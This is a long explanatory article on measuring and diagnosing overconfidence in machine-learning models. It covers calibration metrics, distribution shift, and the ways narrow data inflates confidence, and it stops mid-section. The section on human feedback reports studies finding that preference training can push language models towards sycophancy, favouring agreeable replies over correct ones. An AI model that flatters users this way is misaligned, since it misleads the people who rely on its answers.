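# Overconfident models from narrow training data, and how well retraining on human feedback and fresh data corrects them

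## What calibrated confidence means and how to measure it

A machine-learning model is overconfident if it assigns a probability of 90% to each of 500 answers but gets only 400 of them, or 80%, right. Anyone who trusted the 90% would have expected 50 errors instead of 100. The answers may still be as good as the evidence allowed, but the stated probabilities are too high. People use these probabilities to decide which scans a second radiologist should read, which loans to refuse, or which chatbot replies to check.

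Developers train this kind of model on past cases with known outcomes, called the training data. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs fit those cases. If the cases were few, one-sided, or all from the same year, the model's probabilities are often higher than its accuracy on new cases. Developers try to close this gap with older data, people's corrections of the model's mistakes, and periodic updates. Measuring whether any of this has worked is easy to get wrong.

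### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. In the notation of Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | prediction = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take all the cases that received the value 0.8; in about 80% of them the event should occur. The error at level p is the difference between p and the observed frequency, 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the opening case. Above one half, a positive difference means overconfidence.

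Below one half the sign flips, which trips people up. A 10% forecast of rain is a 90% forecast of no rain. If it rains on 20% of such days the forecast was overconfident, even though its probability of rain was too low. So "too confident" and "too high" are different faults, and an audit needs a separate number for each. (Y can also stand for "the answer was correct" and p for the confidence in that answer, as in the opening case. The arithmetic is the same.)

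You can learn little about a model's calibration from its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives its answers 60% confidence is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small early image classifier with a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's roughly matched its own. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

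Discrimination is how well a model ranks more likely cases above less likely ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged but make even a woman at extreme risk look safe.

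Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk show the practical effect of miscalibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of both on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice as many as the 110 selected by QRISK2.

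Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A forecaster who gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Narrow data and shifting data

Training data can be narrow in several ways. It may have too few examples for the number of parameters, as when an estate agent fits a price formula with 30 adjustable weights to 40 house sales. It may leave out whole kinds of cases, as when a developer trains a skin-lesion app almost entirely on photographs of pale skin. Or it may cover too short a time, as when a shop trains a demand model only on data from March to August but plans to use it through December.

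The data a model receives in use can also differ from the data it learned from, which is called distribution shift. Write X for the description of a case and Y for its outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out the standard division, by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes:

- **Base-rate shift** (also "label shift"): P(Y) changes, while cases with a given outcome look as they did before. Flu patients have the same symptoms in July as in January, but there are far fewer of them.
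- **Input shift** ("covariate shift"): P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. A bank opens a branch beside a university and gets many more young applicants, who repay just as often as earlier applicants with the same income and history.
- **Concept drift**: P(Y | X) changes. A city restricts diesel cars, and a diesel of the same age and mileage that used to sell within a month no longer does.

A change in the base rate can make a model miscalibrated without changing how it ranks cases. Suppose half the patients in the training data had flu, and the model correctly gave patients with certain symptoms a 90% chance of having it. The symptoms raised the odds of flu from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of nine. In July only one patient in ten has flu, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same symptoms raise them to 1 to 1, or 50%. A frozen model, one not updated since its first training, still outputs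 90%.

Real shifts rarely fit neatly into one category. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives COVID-19 as an example of concept drift because hospital admissions moved sharply towards higher-risk patients, but a change in who gets admitted is at least partly an input shift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests dropping the requirement that P(Y | X) stay fixed under input shift, since an unmeasured factor can easily change both the mix of cases and their relation to the outcome. It is therefore safer to treat the name given to a shift as a guess about its cause.

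People also confuse the effects of narrow data with those of shift. An overfitted model, one that has absorbed chance patterns in its training cases, does badly on new cases even when nothing in the world has changed. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, think a noticeable share of reported failures at new sites are really due to overfitting. They define a site as a place and a time, so the same hospital three years later counts as a new one. Testing the model on held-out cases from the original source helps to separate the two, because a problem that already appears there cannot come from the move to a new site.

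Calibration drift is the worsening of a frozen model's calibration over time. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery. As patients and surgical practice changed, its predicted mortality came to be more than twice the observed mortality.

### Corrections and preferences

"Human feedback" includes both corrections, which record what was true, and preferences, which record what somebody liked. For example, a pathologist makes a correction by checking the biopsy and changing a label from benign to malignant. Someone who picks one of two replies from a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is giving a preference.

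Only corrections supply the Y in the definition of calibration. An auditor with 500 checked answers can count how many of those marked 90% confident were right. Preferences don't allow this count, because the preferred answer in a pair may be wrong, and so may the other.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard set-up for preference training, in which developers fit a score r so that the probability of people preferring reply y to reply y′ equals F(r(y) − r(y′)), where F is typically the logistic function. The score reflects truth only as far as the raters reward it. If they favour replies that affirm their own stance, the learned score will favour agreement. The paper contrasts this with verifiable rewards, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker. These track correctness directly, so for calibration purposes they belong with corrections.

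People's preferences between replies seem to depart from truth less than many assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded replies in three collections of human choices for how strongly they validated the user. Ties were the most common result in all three. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The grader was a language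 model, though it matched the majority of human labellers on about 92% of test items. Preferences therefore carry some information about truth, but how much depends on who is voting and on what, which makes them a poor standard for judging a probability.

### The audit, step by step

The auditor first sets aside recent cases that represent what the model now handles, with outcomes established independently of the model. The choice of cases matters more than any formula later applied to them. A random slice of the original training data is unsuitable because the average prediction there matches the event rate more or less automatically, as Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019. Predictions that are too high or too low on average therefore only show up as such on data from another place or a later time.

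The test sample must also be truly separate from the training data. Lasko and colleagues note that the developers of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, first split their data by image instead of by patient, so the training and test sets contained information about the same patients. The outcome must also be defined the same way as in training. A sepsis model from the medical records company Epic performed worse on outside data partly because the testers defined sepsis more carefully.

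The 2019 paper repeats a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without, but says this minimum needs more research. For smaller samples, it says that calculating only the calibration intercept and slope is defensible.

**Draw the reliability diagram.** Group the cases by stated probability, commonly into five or ten groups, and plot each group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis against its observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it, to the right of one half, mean overconfidence. The bare diagram gives no hint of how many cases stand behind each point, a limitation Guo and colleagues mention, so the counts and intervals should go on it too. Take 1,000 predictions that include the 500 from the opening:

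| Stated probability | Cases | Correct | Share correct | Approximate 95% interval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.00 |

The gaps in the top two rows are much larger than the noise. The bottom row shows a gap of zero, but the true gap could be several points in either direction.

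**Fit the intercept and slope.** The auditor runs a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own prediction:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. A slope b below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. To get the calibration intercept, statisticians fix b at 1 and fit only a. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high overall, and a positive one means they are too low. If a and b are fitted together, a is only the correction at p = 0.5. Reports do not always make clear which intercept they give.

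In the example, the intercept a is about −0.47 when b is fixed at 1. Fitting both a and b gives a ≈ −0.07 and b ≈ 0.65, which lowers a stated 90% to 80%. "Too high" and "too extreme" largely coincide here because no stated value is below one half.

Medical models often rank patients well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a 2024 worked example by Van Calster and colleagues, it ranked 894 women well, with an AUC of 0.91, and its slope of 0.93 meant that the spread of its predictions was about right. But its intercept was 0.81 and there were 23% more cancers than predicted, so its probabilities were too low overall. In the 2019 paper, a model for obstructed coronary arteries got both the level and the spread wrong on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

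These numbers need intervals as well. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival*, a test in Taiwan of a score for patients whose hearts stop outside hospital, reports an intercept of +0.71 and a slope of 0.90. It treats the slope as sound because the 95% interval, 0.62 to 1.18, includes 1, but the interval also includes a slope as poor as the one in Innsbruck. The score clearly underpredicted survival in this test, but there is little evidence on whether its predictions were too spread out or too close together.

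The curve can be far from the diagonal even when the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, so these numbers cannot replace the diagram.

**Compute the expected calibration error and the Brier score.** The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, or bins, weighted by their size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − average stated probability|.

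In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, so the stated confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded 0 or 1. Each correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the 500 cases at 0.9 add 4 + 81 = 85. The 300 cases at 0.7 add 75 and the 200 at 0.5 add 50. Dividing the total of 210 by 1,000 cases gives a score of 0.210.

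Replacing the stated values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 reduces the ECE on these cases to zero and the Brier score by 0.008, to 0.202. That drop equals the weighted average of the squared gaps. The remaining 0.202 comes from uncertainty within the three groups, which giving each group a different value can't remove. The AUC stays at about 0.65 because the order of the cases has not changed. This is the simplest form of recalibration. For neural networks, the usual choice is temperature scaling, a version with one parameter. Because the new values came from these same 1,000 cases, the auditor has to test them on others.

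Both measures are useful because a model can have a perfect ECE without separating better answers from worse ones. Suppose a second model assigns 0.68, the overall share correct, to every one of the 1,000 answers. Its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is 0.218, worse than that of the overconfident model, which does separate them. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that in expectation only the true probabilities achieve the best value, while ECE is not. But a Brier score is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how common the event is. Always predicting the base rate scores 0.25 when the event happens half the time and 0.09 when it happens one time in ten, so comparisons between models make sense only on the same cases.

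**A model can look calibrated overall but be miscalibrated within subgroups.** The bottom row of the table has a gap of zero. If its 200 cases came equally from two hospitals, with 70 of 100 answers correct at one and 30 of 100 at the other, the stated 50% would be 20 points too low at the first hospital and 20 points too high at the second. The diagram, the ECE, and the intercept and slope over all the cases would stay the same. If the second hospital later sent three quarters of the cases, accuracy in this row would drop to 40% and the model would be overconfident there, although nothing had changed inside either hospital. An audit of a model facing shifting data should therefore repeat the diagram for every group whose share might change. In medicine that includes groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, which Bedford and colleagues also want checked for fairness. Sample size limits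 these checks, because each group needs enough cases for its own curve.

### Why the calibration error depends on bins and sample size

Opposite errors can also cancel within a single bin. For example, a model might have a confidence of 0.9 in half of its predictions, with 80% correct, and 0.6 in the other half, with 70% correct. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 would have an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so the ECE would be zero. Putting the two halves in separate bins would raise the ECE to 0.10.

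Narrow bins have the opposite problem of making a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations never cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's predictions all lie near 0.8, and 200 test cases are split into ten bins of 20. The share correct in each bin differs from 0.8 by about 7 percentage points on average, so the model gets an ECE of around 0.07. With 2,000 cases it gets about 0.02. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a million samples of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated model. With the customary 15 bins of equal width, the ECE was systematically large. The bias is worst for the best-calibrated models. An ECE of 0.05 on a small test set may therefore be mostly noise, and ECEs from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

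It also affects decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. The standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true calibration error in three cases out of ten. Their own variant, which uses as many bins with equal numbers of cases as it can while accuracy still rises with confidence, did so in seven. Their estimate of the true error came from a fitted curve, so these results are slightly uncertain. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width.

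Binned estimates of calibration error improve only slowly with more data. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, and the bound on the estimate's error shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. Newer estimators are designed to avoid bins. The one in *V-ECE* (2026) compares predictions with a fitted recalibration function. To estimate the absolute gap, that function only has to fall on the correct side of each prediction, which is easier than getting the size of the gap right.

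A simple simulation, which works with any estimator, can check whether a measured ECE is just sampling noise. The simulation draws random outcomes from the stated probabilities, as if they were true, and computes the ECE, repeating this a few thousand times. This gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a sample of the same size. For the 1,000 predictions in the table, it is a little under 0.02, so the observed 0.08 is too large to be sampling noise alone.

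### Reading confidence from a language model

All of this requires a probability, p. A classifier outputs one with each prediction, but a chatbot outputs text, so someone has to decide what counts as its confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods, which fall into three families.

- **Token probabilities.** A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The evaluator combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens, often as a geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long.
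- **A stated percentage.** The evaluator simply asks. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) the prompt contains the question and the model's full answer and requests a number from 0 to 100.
- **Agreement between samples.** The evaluator puts the same question to the model many times with some randomness switched on. If 14 of 20 answers agree, the confidence is 0.7.

None of these measures can be treated as a probability of being correct until an audit shows that it matches how often the model is right. Stated percentages tend to cluster on a few values, which limits the choice of useful thresholds. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) smooths them by averaging the percentages the model could have written, weighted by the probabilities it gave their digits. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*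 (2026), rewording the request does not reliably reduce overconfidence, though combining stated percentages with repeated sampling can help.

Whether a model appears overconfident can depend on how its confidence is read. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters on four question sets and changed only the text placed before each answer when they read its token probability. After the bare question, average confidence was 0.149, and confidence was below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, average confidence was 0.732, and confidence was above accuracy in all 20. The ranking of the answers also changed, with average AUC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Changing how ECE was estimated made far less difference. An auditor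 who wants to track a language model over time should therefore read its confidence under the prompt used in operation and keep that prompt fixed between audits, so that a change in wording isn't mistaken for drift.

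## Why narrow training data produces overconfident models

Narrow data can make a model overconfident in several ways, and fixing one may not fix another. Suppose a hospital collects ten times as many scans as before. The extra scans will help if the old model had too few examples for its number of parameters, but they will hardly help if the problem is a kind of tumour that is missing from both the old scans and the new ones. An auditor who finds a gap between confidence and accuracy therefore also needs to know what caused it.

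### Too few examples for the number of parameters

Overconfidence appears even in logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds up the results to get log-odds z, and turns these into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that outcomes really do follow such a formula and that the developer has many more examples than weights. One might expect the fitted model to err in both directions about equally. Bai and colleagues proved that it errs towards overconfidence. With d weights and n training examples, for every stated probability p above one half,

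p − true rate ≈ C · d/n,

where C is a positive number that depends on p and on how strongly the features predict the outcome. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the gap but does not reverse it.

Models trained on narrow data are overconfident mainly because their fitted weights are too large. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 cases with 800 features, or five cases per feature, which students often hear is reasonably safe. The fitted weights scattered around 1.5 times their true values, and the model gave many cases a predicted probability near 0 or 1 when the true probability was far from that value.

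The inflation comes from the fitting method. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable, and those outcomes are partly due to chance. With 800 weights to adjust, some combination will always fit part of the chance variation as well as the real pattern. The features then seem to separate the two outcomes better than they really do, so larger weights raise the likelihood. The chance variation is different in new cases, so the large weights make the model's predictions for them overconfident.

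The relative sizes of the weights are also slightly wrong, with some features getting too much weight and others too little. In another simulation of the same size, Sur and Candès found that the weights of useless features had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the 2.66 given by the textbook formula.

Bai and colleagues combine both errors in one formula. Write w* for the list of true weights and ŵ for the fitted list, ‖w*‖ and ‖ŵ‖ for their lengths (the square root of the sum of squared weights), and θ for the angle between them. Then

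gap at p = p − E[ σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · logit(p) + sin θ · ‖w*‖ · Z ) ],

where Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. The first term inside σ converts the model's log-odds into the average true log-odds of the cases that received them. The second term is the part of the true log-odds that the fitted weights miss. It averages to zero in log-odds but not in probability. Near the top of the scale σ flattens out, so a rise in log-odds adds less probability than an equal fall takes away.

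Take true weights of length 2, fitted weights of length 2.5 and a cosine of 0.95, and ask what a stated 90% is worth.

1. The logit of 0.90 is 2.197.
2. The multiplier is (2 / 2.5) × 0.95 = 0.76, so the average true log-odds are 0.76 × 2.197 = 1.67. On their own these would give a probability of 84%.
3. The sine of the angle is 0.312, so the true log-odds of individual cases vary around 1.67 with a standard deviation of 0.312 × 2 = 0.62.
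4. Averaging σ over that variation gives about 0.825.

A predicted probability of 90% therefore corresponds to a true rate of about 83%. The true rate would be 85% if only the length of the fitted weights were wrong, and 87.5% if only their direction were wrong. Even weights of the correct length can therefore produce some overconfidence. To be calibrated at 90%, this model would need fitted weights with a length of about 1.8, which is shorter than the true weights. This is why penalising large weights (regularisation) or using a prior that favours small ones can help.

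The theorem assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, the true relation is logistic, and the fit uses no regularisation. It also assumes that the number of weights, d, and the number of examples, n, grow together, with d/n fixed at a small value. Classical theory instead holds d fixed while n grows, so the error at a given level shrinks with the square root of n and is about equally likely to fall in either direction. A model with five features and 10,000 cases is closer to the classical situation, so the auditor should mostly expect noise from it.

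Bai and colleagues also tested the result in simulations with 100 weights. The model was overconfident at every ratio they tried, from 100 examples per weight down to four, and the formula matched the simulated curves almost exactly. They then fitted logistic regression to 25,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with 3,072 pixel values each. Pixel values are far from independent and normally distributed, but the model was still overconfident, both on the true labels and on artificial labels that followed a logistic formula exactly.

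They also proved that there is an exception when another S-shaped curve replaces the logistic one in both the data and the model. The model can then be underconfident where the curve bends upward. They constructed such a curve, but it made the model underconfident only for predictions between about 0.50 and 0.51. Any curve that levels off at 1 has to bend downward somewhere above one half, and by the theorem the model is overconfident wherever it does. So no curve of this type can make the model underconfident at all levels.

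With few enough examples, some weighting of the features puts every positive training case on one side of a line and every negative case on the other. Statisticians call such data separable. Scaling up all the weights then always improves the fit, so no finite set of weights is best. As the weights grow, the predictions approach 0 and 1, however uncertain the outcomes are.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, worked out where this happens in one simple setting. They made the labels so noisy that even a classifier with the true weights would be wrong 35% of the time. Below about 2.4 examples per weight, the data were still separable, and the trained classifier gave nearly every case a probability close to 0 or 1. Only cases almost exactly on the dividing line received a 75%, and on average those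 cases were equally likely to belong to either class, so the stated probability was 25 points too high.

A model's overconfidence may not show in its accuracy. With less noisy labels and ten examples per weight, Clarté and colleagues found that unregularised logistic regression was overconfident, though its error rate was 17.4%, close to the 17.3% of the best possible method. That method, which averages over all the weights that the data leave plausible, was perfectly calibrated. Strong regularisation made the logistic model underconfident. More data didn't completely remove the calibration error, because the labels came from a slightly different curve from the one in the model. At a stated confidence of 75%, the gap settled at about 0.1 percentage points, which is negligible, but a worse mismatch between the model and the world could leave a larger gap.

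The sign of this cause is a calibration slope below 1 on held-out cases from the original source, about 0.7 in the worked example. The developer can then refit the same model on a random half of the training cases. If the ratio d/n is the cause, the gap should roughly double. This check is safer than counting cases per feature. Sur and Candès conclude that the common rule of at least ten events per variable fails when the number of features is large.

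### Kinds of case that are missing from training

A training set can contain many examples and still omit entire kinds of case. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured how this affects a model's confidence. They trained image classifiers to name a broad category, such as dog or fungus, using images of only some of the subtypes in each category. They then tested the classifiers on new images of those subtypes and on images of subtypes absent from training. Every test image belonged to a category the classifier had been trained to name, even when its subtype, such as a particular breed of dog, was new.

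Their largest dataset, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes seen in training and 3,872 unseen. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 have only two seen and two unseen subtypes per category. In iNat-25, the categories are 25 biological orders and the subtypes are species, 3,427 seen and 3,427 unseen. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, in percentage points. The last column shows the results after Su and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant to soften its probabilities. They chose the constant using held-out images of seen subtypes.

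| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen | ECE after temperature scaling, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 1.4 → 17.8 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 2.2 → 19.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 1.6 → 18.7 |
| iNat-25 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 | 1.4 → 8.3 |

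On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by 30 points on unfamiliar subtypes but confidence fell by only 11, so a network that was nearly calibrated on familiar subtypes became overconfident by more than 20 points. The other architectures, including two modern ones, showed the same pattern. The gap is just as large in Living-17 and Nonliving-26, where the familiar and unfamiliar subtypes come from the same part of the ImageNet collection. This matters because the unfamiliar subtypes in ImageNet-25 come from a different part, and their images might be harder for some unrelated reason.

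Accuracy on iNaturalist falls by 13 points instead of 30 or more. The iNaturalist training set averages about 137 species per order, so a new species usually has close relatives in it.

In ImageNet-25, overconfidence on unseen subtypes also tended to be higher in categories with fewer subtypes in the training data. The rank correlation across all 25 categories was −0.82. The training data had 117 subtypes of dog, and ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 96.0% on unseen dogs, with an ECE of 2.2. The data had only three subtypes of big cat, and on unseen big cats accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, with an ECE of 80.6.

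This correlation could have other causes, so Su and colleagues also varied the number of subtypes directly while keeping the number of training images per category fixed. Going from one subtype to four raised accuracy on unseen subtypes from 26.1% to 45.8% and cut the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes from 30.6 to 22.6 points. The experiment stopped at four subtypes, too few to tell how many would be enough.

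Visible damage to an image lowers a network's confidence much more than an unfamiliar subject does, even when both reduce accuracy equally. Su and colleagues applied standard corruptions to images of seen subtypes, at the strength that reduced ResNet-50's accuracy as much as unseen subtypes did. The degraded images lowered its confidence by 17.3 points on average over the four datasets, and the unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. The drop was larger for degraded images on every dataset, although on iNat-25 only three of the 15 corruptions were mild enough to use.

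The likely reason is that training a network only to say "dog" doesn't require it to distinguish breeds. Its internal features merge them, and the features of a new subtype resemble those of the old ones. Su and colleagues measured how far each test image lay from the training categories in feature space. By this measure, unseen subtypes looked slightly less novel than seen ones. The network's confidence detected unseen subtypes somewhat better, but not well enough to be usable. A threshold that flagged 5% of seen-subtype images caught only 12% to 16% of unseen-subtype images on the three ImageNet datasets, and 6% on iNat-25.

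Pretraining partly reduces overconfidence. Su and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-25 test with a network pretrained on a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The extra ECE on unseen subtypes fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Accuracy still dropped by 28 points, but confidence dropped by 14.5 instead of 11.2. The contrast with corrupted images almost disappeared, and distance in feature space became a fair signal of novelty. Most developers today start from a pretrained model, so the figures in the table probably overstate the overconfidence they would see. Su and colleagues did not test larger pretrained models, or any models for language or tabular data.

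Recalibration on familiar cases did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on seen subtypes to between 1.4 and 2.2 points across the four datasets, but the ECE on unseen subtypes remained between 8.3 and 19.6 points. On iNat-25, where it appears to have worked best, the unseen ECE fell by 11 points, but most of that drop came from correcting overconfidence that ResNet-50 already had on seen species. The gap between unseen and seen ECE narrowed only from 9.0 to 6.9 points. Vector scaling, which has more parameters, did worse than temperature scaling on unseen subtypes in three of the four datasets.

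Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature directly to the unseen subtypes, using labels that nobody would have in practice. This reduced the unseen ECE to between 2 and 5 points but raised the seen ECE to about 10. A single temperature therefore cannot calibrate both groups, and the auditor usually cannot tell which group a case belongs to. On ImageNet-25, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on unseen subtypes, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.93 on seen ones. No temperature would have fixed this, because rescaling barely changes how cases rank by confidence.

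The sign of missing kinds is a model that passes on randomly held-out cases and fails when the auditor holds out a whole kind. The check has three steps:

1. List the kinds of case within each outcome class and count how many the training data contain.
2. Starting with the classes that have the fewest kinds, remove one kind from the training data, retrain, and draw the reliability diagram for the removed kind alone.
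3. If retraining costs too much, collect a few hundred labelled cases of a kind known to be absent and test the existing model on those.

Subtype counts are only a guide to where to look first. In ImageNet-25, vegetables had 11 seen subtypes and an ECE of 27.5 on unseen ones, while amphibians had eight and an ECE of 9.8. Time can also define a kind. A random sample of a shop's data from March to August will not reveal that its demand model was never trained on Christmas shopping.

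### Inputs far from all the training data

Unseen subtypes looked familiar to the network. But many networks are built in a way that makes them highly confident even on inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

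Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate, and the score with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a steadily growing margin.

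The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. If the leading score is αg + c above its only rival, where α is the distance travelled and g and c are constants, the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−(αg + c))),

which approaches 1 as α grows. With g = 0.4 and c = 0, the confidence is 88% at a distance of 5, 98% at 10 and 99.97% at 20. None of this depends on whether the training data contained anything in that direction. The proof only requires that no two classes have exactly the same rates in the outer region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

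Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. Dividing the scores by 2 halves g, so the network reaches the same confidence at twice the distance. By contrast, the scores of a radial basis function network depend on how close the input is to individual training examples, and Hein and colleagues show that such a network approaches equal probabilities for all classes as the distance grows.

Logistic regression has the same fault, since its log-odds are linear even outside the range of the training data. Suppose a bank fits a model to applicants earning between £20,000 and £90,000 and finds that the odds of repayment rise with income. If an applicant reports an income of £2 million, the model will give a probability of repayment close to 100%, even though the bank has no data on such applicants and the reported income may well be a typing error.

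The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the effect. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on new images from those classes. Its average confidence was 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on images of blurred random noise. It should have been 10% on both, since the network had no basis for choosing among the ten classes. The result varied with the training data, and a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of only 46% on the same sort of noise. The proof does not cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they normalise their internal values for every input.

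Adding noise images to the training data and penalizing any confidence above chance on them lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise to 10% without reducing accuracy. Confidence on house numbers dropped to 33%, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other subjects, it stayed at 76%. Training on noise therefore did little to lower confidence on unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, which are harder to handle than noise and probably more common in use.

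The auditor can test for this fault by feeding the model inputs that have no right answer, such as noise, images from another field, or records with one value multiplied by ten or a hundred. The model's confidence should fall towards chance as the inputs get further from the training data. If it stays high or rises, the model needs a separate check on its inputs before anyone relies on its probabilities. A model that passes this test may still be overconfident on kinds of input missing from its training data, since those can lie close to the training data in feature space.

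### Training that continues after the labels fit

Large neural networks can usually fit all their training labels. Training continues after that because the loss keeps falling. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which for each case is −ln(the probability given to the correct answer), so it reaches zero only when every correct answer has a probability of 100%.

Suppose a network with two possible answers gets every training case right at 90% confidence, for a loss of 0.105 per case. Doubling all its scores raises the confidence to 98.8% and lowers the loss to 0.012, without changing any answers. If the network is equally confident on new cases but right on only 80% of them, the same doubling raises its loss there from 0.54 to 0.89, because each wrong answer now carries 98.8% confidence. Training responds only to the loss on the training cases, so the scores keep growing. Logistic regression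 on separable data has the same problem. In a network, the growth ends only when the developer stops the training or a penalty on large weights balances it.

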